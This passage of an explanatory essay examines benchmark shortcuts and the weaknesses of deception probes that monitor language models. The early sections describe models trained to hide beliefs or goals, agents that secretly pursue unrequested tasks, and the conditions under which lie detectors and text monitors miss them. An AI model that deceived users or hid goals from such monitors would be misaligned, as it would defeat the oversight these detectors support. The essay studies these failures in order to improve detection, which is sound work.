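where the baselines are always giving the most common label and a classifier that sees only the text of the question. This is a sensible standard, although part of the gain may be the selection luck that Roth measured if researchers pick the probe's best layer using the test data.

### Detecting lies

Deception probes have an additional difficulty, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. The easiest way to get examples of lies is to tell a model to lie, but then the label can be predicted from the instruction alone.

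von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question they had the model answer once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. A one-rule baseline that looks only at the opening instructions would get every label right. To remove this shortcut, they placed the true and false answers after the same instructions. Many of the eight published probes they tried then failed to distinguish them.

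Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]", so a probe that tracks obedience to the instruction rather than truth gets the labels backwards. In another, the false answer is more probable than the true one. In the third, the false answer matches the private belief of the character the model is playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. The team's own new probe passed all three, but they designed it after seeing how the others failed, so tests by another team would be better evidence.

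Probes also tend to do badly on new kinds of lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard probe on ten datasets and got an average AUC of 0.689. When they trained a separate probe on each dataset, nine of the ten probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993. The wording of the instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation between probes. Picking the best wording for each dataset raised the average AUC to 0.797, but they used the test results to pick it.

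In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even larger drop. Six kinds of probe had average AUCs between 0.41 and 0.48 on four new kinds of lies, compared with 0.93 for probes trained within each dataset. For models that falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, most AUCs were below 0.2. The probes consistently rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies, which suggests that they had learned a cue that accompanied lies in their training data but accompanies honest answers in this dataset.

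Both teams mainly compare probes with other probes. A word-count baseline would be most useful alongside the scores of 0.93 and 0.993, because a probe can reach such scores by learning the wording of the lies in one dataset. False alarms suggest the same weakness. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested published deception probes on honest text that resembles deception. The probes often flagged both sarcasm and recited falsehoods.

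### Deception probes with a simpler rival

Several studies from 2026 compare their detectors with a simple baseline that uses either text alone or the model's answer to a direct question. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and trained a classifier on word counts from the models' answers. Probes trained on the models' internal representations did only slightly better, so most of their performance could have come from the wording.

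In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide a belief and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed it. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine grammar when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The team tested two probes and a detector that uses the model's output probabilities. On models that had merely been told to lie, these detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, they scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the team had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief.

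The best results for probes come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, split equally between truthful and deceptive, with controls for length and number of messages. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly carrying out a second task the user had not asked for, and compared them with language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. This comparison tests whether the activations add anything, but because the text monitors are themselves black boxes, it doesn't test whether a readable rule would be enough.

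| Test | Rival | Rival's score | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers (*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*) | Word count | 0.84 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.08 higher |
| Models trained to hide something (Cooney and colleagues) | Language model that reads the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Agents with a secret task (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Language model that reads the actions | 0.977 | 0.987 |
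| Models denying a hidden goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Asking the model | 0.913 | 0.908 |

The scores are AUCs, except in the second row, which gives balanced accuracy and includes the detector based on output probabilities.

The gap of 0.010 for agents with a secret task understates the benefit of the probes because it is based on an average over all possible cut-offs, while a practical monitor has to work at a low false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor on the agent where the difference was largest.

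Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a probe on a case where the text couldn't help. They used two models that give the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. A word count could do no better than chance at telling them apart, while the probe had an AUC of 0.995. This is the strongest evidence here that a probe can detect something that isn't in the text.

The last row of the table shows that a simpler method can sometimes recover the same information. It covers eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The baseline is to ask the model, after a denial, whether it answered truthfully, and to compare the probabilities it gives to "no" and "yes". The median AUC of this baseline was slightly higher than the probe's. The activations evidently contain the information, but on these models the probe had no overall advantage over asking.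 The test included only lies that were clear from the models' written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about models with vaguer beliefs.

### Why a false pass matters more for a detector

A shortcut in a benchmark makes a model look better than it is, but users may find out when the model fails at their own tasks. If a safety detector misses a problem, people may release the model or stop investigating it, and nothing then prompts them to discover the mistake.

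An error in an earlier deception probe shows how much can depend on this. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set its cut-off, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. The share of missed lies therefore rose from 4% to 26.8%, nearly seven times as many. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers in an audit are lies. If the original figure were right, the chance that an answer is a lie even though the probe did not flag it would be

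(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

With the corrected figure, the chance is 2.9%. If the probe has learned only a shortcut and flags lies in a new setting no more often than honest answers, the chance is still 10%. The lack of an alarm would then provide no information, but an auditor who trusted the original figure would believe the risk was 0.4%.

How good a detector has to be depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues write that moderate accuracy is helpful when a detector is one of many clues in an investigation, but they judge that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with at least 95% probability". The results from Hollinsworth and colleagues are more encouraging, but one model they tested pursued a goal only for certain customers, and their probe missed nearly all the lies it told other customers about that goal. The team suggests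 that the model may not have believed it had the goal in those conversations.

Running a faulty detector more often may not help, because mistakes caused by a shortcut aren't independent. If a probe misses 26.8% of lies at random, three independent checks will all miss a liar only about 2% of the time (0.268³). But Devbunova's standard probe missed every test in casual language, so three casual prompts would have produced three misses. Researchers also have few real cases that could reveal such blind spots. Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody has examples of the highly capable, misaligned models these detectors are meant to catch, so researchers have to test the detectors on models they have instructed or trained to lie.

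## How could transparent baselines work as a routine alarm?

Researchers found many of the faults described so far only after publication, often because somebody happened to try a simple model. Test makers could catch more of them before release by always running simple models and deciding in advance which results to investigate.

### An alarm procedure

The test maker starts by listing the baselines and writing down the score each one should get. The table gives examples for five kinds of test. The triggers are only illustrations, because every field would need its own.

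| Test | Baseline | Expected score | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with four options | Model trained on the options alone | 25% | 95% interval entirely above 30% |
| Agent benchmark | Agent that does nothing | 0% | Any pass |
| Deception probe | Word count on the same texts | AUC of 0.5 | 95% interval entirely above 0.55 |
| Diagnosis from X-rays | Records without the image | Well below the image model | Within 0.05 of the image model, or above it |
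| Prediction from a table | Logistic regression and a short tree | Within 0.05 of the black box | A larger gap |

Without a written expectation, people can explain away almost any baseline score. If a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the tasks, a benchmark's makers can argue that leaving things alone is a skill. If they had written down an expected score of 0% beforehand, they would have to investigate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls preregistration best practice. This means agreeing on the experiments before testing a model. Such a plan could easily include the baselines and triggers.

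Tuning the baselines fairly is harder, because everyone involved gains from a weak one. A weak options-only solver makes a test look sound, and a weak logistic regression makes a new model look impressive. The baseline should get the same training data and as many attempts as the black box, and its settings should be chosen using data that are not used for the final score. For tuning prompts, the International Network suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. The same split would work for baselines. Ideally, someone with no stake in the result would do the tuning.

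Training the baseline matters too. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, a language model given no visual input scored almost the same before training on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about videos, as it did on another visual benchmark. Training on each benchmark's text then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on the other. Testing only the untrained model would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound.

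The baseline's score should then appear beside every headline result, measured on the same test items and with its own margin of error. If a baseline sets off a trigger, the test maker reruns both models, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | What a fall in the black box's score suggests | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | It had memorised test cases | Near-copies may remain |
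| Keep each person's cases in one set | It had recognised people | People from the same hospital may still look alike |
| Train on earlier cases and test on later ones | It had used later information | A shortcut that never changes survives |
| Drop suspect features and refit | It had relied on those features | Other features may reveal the same thing |
| Test on independently collected data | It had used something peculiar to the original data | The new cases may simply be harder |

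The baseline's score helps to interpret each fall, because a test that is simply harder will usually lower both scores.

Korkmaz's software for finding leaks includes such a comparison. It runs a suspect procedure and a careful one on the same repeated splits and subtracts the scores. The package gives a significance test after five repeats and an interval after ten, and recommends at least 20. If the splits differ, it withholds the test, because either the features or the split could then have caused the difference in scores.

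### A worked example

Suppose a deception detector reaches an AUC of 0.95, and a word count trained on the same transcripts reaches 0.91. The gap of 0.04 looks small, but the word count left only 0.09 to gain. A skill score expresses the gap as a share of that remaining distance:

skill = (model − baseline) / (perfect − baseline) = (0.95 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.44

The detector closes 44% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. A skill of 0 would mean that it did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill would mean that it did worse.

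The same scores can also be measured from chance, as in Hand's comparison of linear rules with the best methods. By that measure, the word count achieves (0.91 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or 91%, of the detector's improvement over guessing. Both percentages are correct, but a developer would probably prefer to quote the 44% and a critic the 91%, so it's best to publish the two AUCs as well.

The difference also needs a margin of error. Both models judge the same cases, so an unusually easy sample raises both scores. The standard error of the difference takes this into account:

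*s* = √(*s*_D² + *s*_B² − 2*r* × *s*_D × *s*_B)

where *s*_D and *s*_B are the standard errors of the detector and the baseline, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With 100 lies and 100 honest answers, a common approximation gives 0.016 for the detector and 0.021 for the word count. If *r* is 0.5, then *s* is about 0.019, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.00 to 0.08. The detector may therefore have closed almost none of the distance or nearly 90% of it. With 1,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.03 and 0.05.

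Researchers can avoid guessing *r* by redrawing the test cases at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recomputing both scores each time. If several answers come from one conversation, researchers should redraw whole conversations, because those answers aren't independent.

Even a precise skill score leaves out something important, which is how the detector does on the cases that the baseline gets wrong. With its AUC of 0.91, the word count ranks 91 of every 100 pairs of a lie and an honest answer correctly. Here are two detectors that both score 0.95:

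| | Right, of the 91 pairs the word count gets right | Right, of the 9 it gets wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 91 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Detector B | 87 | 8 | 0.95 |

Both detectors have a skill of 0.44. Detector A could just be making better use of the same wording, perhaps by taking word order into account. Detector B gets 89% of the hard pairs right, so it must be using information that the word count lacks. If we are worried about a model that lies in ordinary language, the hard pairs matter most and detector B is the better choice.

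We selected the hard pairs because word count gets them wrong, so a detector that only copied word count would score 0% on them. That makes the reference point 0%, not 50%. These pairs are also likely to include a disproportionate number of mislabelled answers, which would lower even a perfect detector's score.

### Choosing thresholds from costs

A threshold that is too low wastes time on sound results, and one that is too high lets leaks through. Suppose a check costs *C* and finds an existing leak with probability *d*, and a missed leak costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the result leaks, the check is worth doing when

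*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*d* × *L*)

As an invented example, suppose a missed leak wastes 100 days of other people's work. Removing duplicates takes one day and finds half of the leaks, so it is worth doing if the probability of a leak, *p*, is above 2%. External validation takes 60 days and finds 90% of them, so it is worth doing only if *p* is above 67%.

In the earlier Bayes example, the probability of a leak was 81% after a large gap and 18% without one. Given those figures, the test maker should take easy steps, such as removing duplicates, every time and collect new data only after an alarm.

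External validation is easier to justify for safety detectors. If a missed fault is as bad as losing 1,000 days, validation is worth doing whenever *p* is above 7%. A probability of 18% is well above that, so developers should validate such a detector externally even if its baselines raise no alarm.

Test makers can measure how often an alarm goes off by trying it on data with planted leaks and on clean data. Korkmaz did this for a quick test that shuffles the outcomes and checks whether the model's predictions fit the shuffled outcomes as well as the real ones. On clean data with nothing to predict, the test raised an alarm in 7.8% of runs, although its nominal rate was 5%. It also often raised an alarm on clean data with real signal, because it only checks whether the predictions beat chance. The clean data for such a trial should therefore include real signal.

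Running many baselines also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent baselines has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Requiring each baseline to pass a stricter test, at 0.25% instead of 5%, brings the overall chance back to about 5%.

### Checklists and automatic checks

Existing tools cover parts of this procedure. Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets, with 21 questions that make researchers argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population the claim is about. They report that the sheets would have caught the leaks in all four faulty civil war papers, but this was an easy test because they already knew what the errors were. They also acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may falsely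 reassure reviewers. A baseline is a useful complement because it can reveal a leak that the researchers believe they have avoided.

Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on REFORMS, a broader checklist with 32 items. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* presents it with the example of a study that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy but had leakage. The checklist covers separate training and test data, duplicates, the legitimacy of features, margins of error and external validity. It also includes an item on justifying baselines, but the guidelines in Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template* apply that item only to studies that make a baseline comparison, so a study with no baseline can still satisfy the checklist.

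Other tools search a program's code for leaks. Alturayeif and Hassine describe one that follows the data through a program and was 92.9% accurate. It found leakage in about 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). Another tool found 30 real leaks in 2,088 notebooks, or about 1.4%. The two tools probably differ in what they count as a leak. Alturayeif and Hassine also trained their own detector, which reached an F2 score of 0.72. The F2 score penalises missed leaks more than false alarms.

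Such a fault in the code doesn't necessarily inflate the score. Scaling all the data together is a leak, for instance, but Roth found that it barely changed the AUC. A code checker is therefore good at finding mistakes but can't show how much they affect the score.

Some commercial software automatically runs a one-feature baseline on every column. DataRobot's *Data quality checks* describes a score from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The software warns the user above 0.85 and removes the feature above 0.975. *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, the manual for a rival product, gives its thresholds in AUC. One Model, which makes software for personnel data, also uses AUC. The table shows the default settings of all three on the AUC scale.

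| Product | Warns at an AUC of | Removes the feature at |
|---|---|---|
| DataRobot | 0.925 | 0.9875 |
| Driverless AI | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| One Model | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The drug in the earlier example, which 90% of patients and 10% of other people take, has an AUC of 0.90. DataRobot would ignore it, Driverless AI would warn about it and One Model would delete it. A low threshold isn't necessarily better. In the Australian hypertension study, age alone scored 0.680, so One Model would flag a slightly stronger but legitimate predictor as suspicious. Automatic deletion is riskier than a warning, because no threshold can distinguish a leak from a very good predictor.

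These scans also miss duplicates and leaks spread over several columns. In a separate check that deserves wider use, Driverless AI trains a model to tell training rows from test rows. If the model succeeds, the two sets differ systematically, for example in date or source.

### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

Official guidance encourages comparisons but doesn't require simple baselines. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary, so even a baseline recommended there would not be required. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft. It says evaluators "should consider using human or AI baselines", depending on their purpose, but it doesn't recommend a trivial solver or a partial-input baseline. It doesn't cover the design of new tests, and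 for agent benchmarks it refers readers to other sources, including the paper behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

According to the same guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A partial-input baseline would be good evidence of internal validity, but the guidance doesn't mention a rule requiring one. Individual laboratories and private evaluators may have stricter rules.

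Human baselines have received more attention. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for them in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. A human baseline shows whether a score such as 10% is good or poor. It usually won't reveal a shortcut, because people who do the task properly have no reason to look for one.

Secret test data prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they don't remove shortcuts. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. But if the wrong options in a secret test tend to be shorter than the right ones, a model that has learned to pick long options will still score too well.

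### Cost and false alarms

Simple baselines are quick enough to run routinely. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes the closest thing to a routine alarm. Its method splits a benchmark's questions into five parts, trains a text-only language model on four of them, and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every question has been tested. This took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

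A random forest on hand-written features takes seconds on an ordinary processor. It isn't transparent, but it ranks its features by importance. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of its success came from the average size of that type of object. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so a model can answer without watching the video. A person can also find some of these patterns by tallying the answers. More than half of the answers to the counting questions were "2".

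Investigating an alarm takes more work than running the baselines, and some alarms will be false. For example, neural networks outscored an older linear method by 48 points on ImageNet, which would set off any gap alarm, but the lead was just as large on newly collected photographs. So an alarm should lead to further tests, not rejection. Test makers can also restrict the gap alarm to fields where clean data rarely produce large gaps, and skip it for models that have already done well on live forecasts.

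False alarms have some value if test makers publish them. A public record of every alarm and its outcome would begin to show how often a large gap turns out to be leakage. The record would also need a random sample of results that raised no alarm to show how many leaks the baselines miss.

### Filtering a dataset until the baseline fails

A test maker whose baseline succeeds may be tempted to delete the items it solves. Adversarial filtering does this automatically. The best-known version is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a collection of language puzzles. It first trains a language model on a small part of the data and uses that model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers. It then repeats three steps:

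1. Split the items at random many times, and each time train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
2. For each item, calculate how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
3. Delete the most predictable items and start again with the rest.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs found to be full of giveaway words. AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000.

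| Accuracy | Original data | Random subset of equal size | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The filtered test is much harder, but it still contains shortcuts. Guessing would give about 33%, so the second sentence still provides a good deal of information about the answer. People also scored ten points lower, which suggests that the filter removed some sound, easy items or left a larger share of badly labelled ones. The lead of the model that saw both sentences fell from 20.6 points to 14.1, so by that measure the test depends less on the first sentence than before.

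This happened because AFLite's classifiers had information from both sentences, so it deleted items that were easy for any reason. A filter that removes only items that can be solved without the necessary input should do less damage. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* used hand-written rules, based only on patterns in the answers, to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. The gap between a model's scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic version of the filter widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. With the hand-written rules, the model still scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, so they didn't remove every shortcut either.

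*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that no amount of filtering can solve the problem. Suppose a dataset has four short reviews, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so a word count does no better than guessing. A model that memorises pairs of words gets all four right, but it will misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". The test maker could balance the pairs as well, then groups of three, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model can learn nothing from the data, including what the words mean.

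Results on filtered datasets fit this argument. Schwartz and Stanovsky list several such datasets that models largely solved within a year or two. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Some of the gain is real, since models improved greatly in those years. But HellaSwag's makers had filtered its wrong endings to fool earlier models, and a solver that sees only the endings now gets 87%. As *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) points out, such a test no longer measures whether a model can infer the ending from the context.

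Filtering can also make comparisons between models unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered test sets with 18 different models and found that stronger models produced harder tests. It also found that tests people had written to fool a particular model lowered that model's score more than other models' scores. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect which model the test makers used.

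A baseline used to filter a test can no longer serve as an alarm, because the test maker has deleted the items it would have answered correctly. Test makers who filter should therefore set aside some baselines of a different kind and run them only on the finished test. For example, if the filter used single words, they could set aside a rule based on word overlap.
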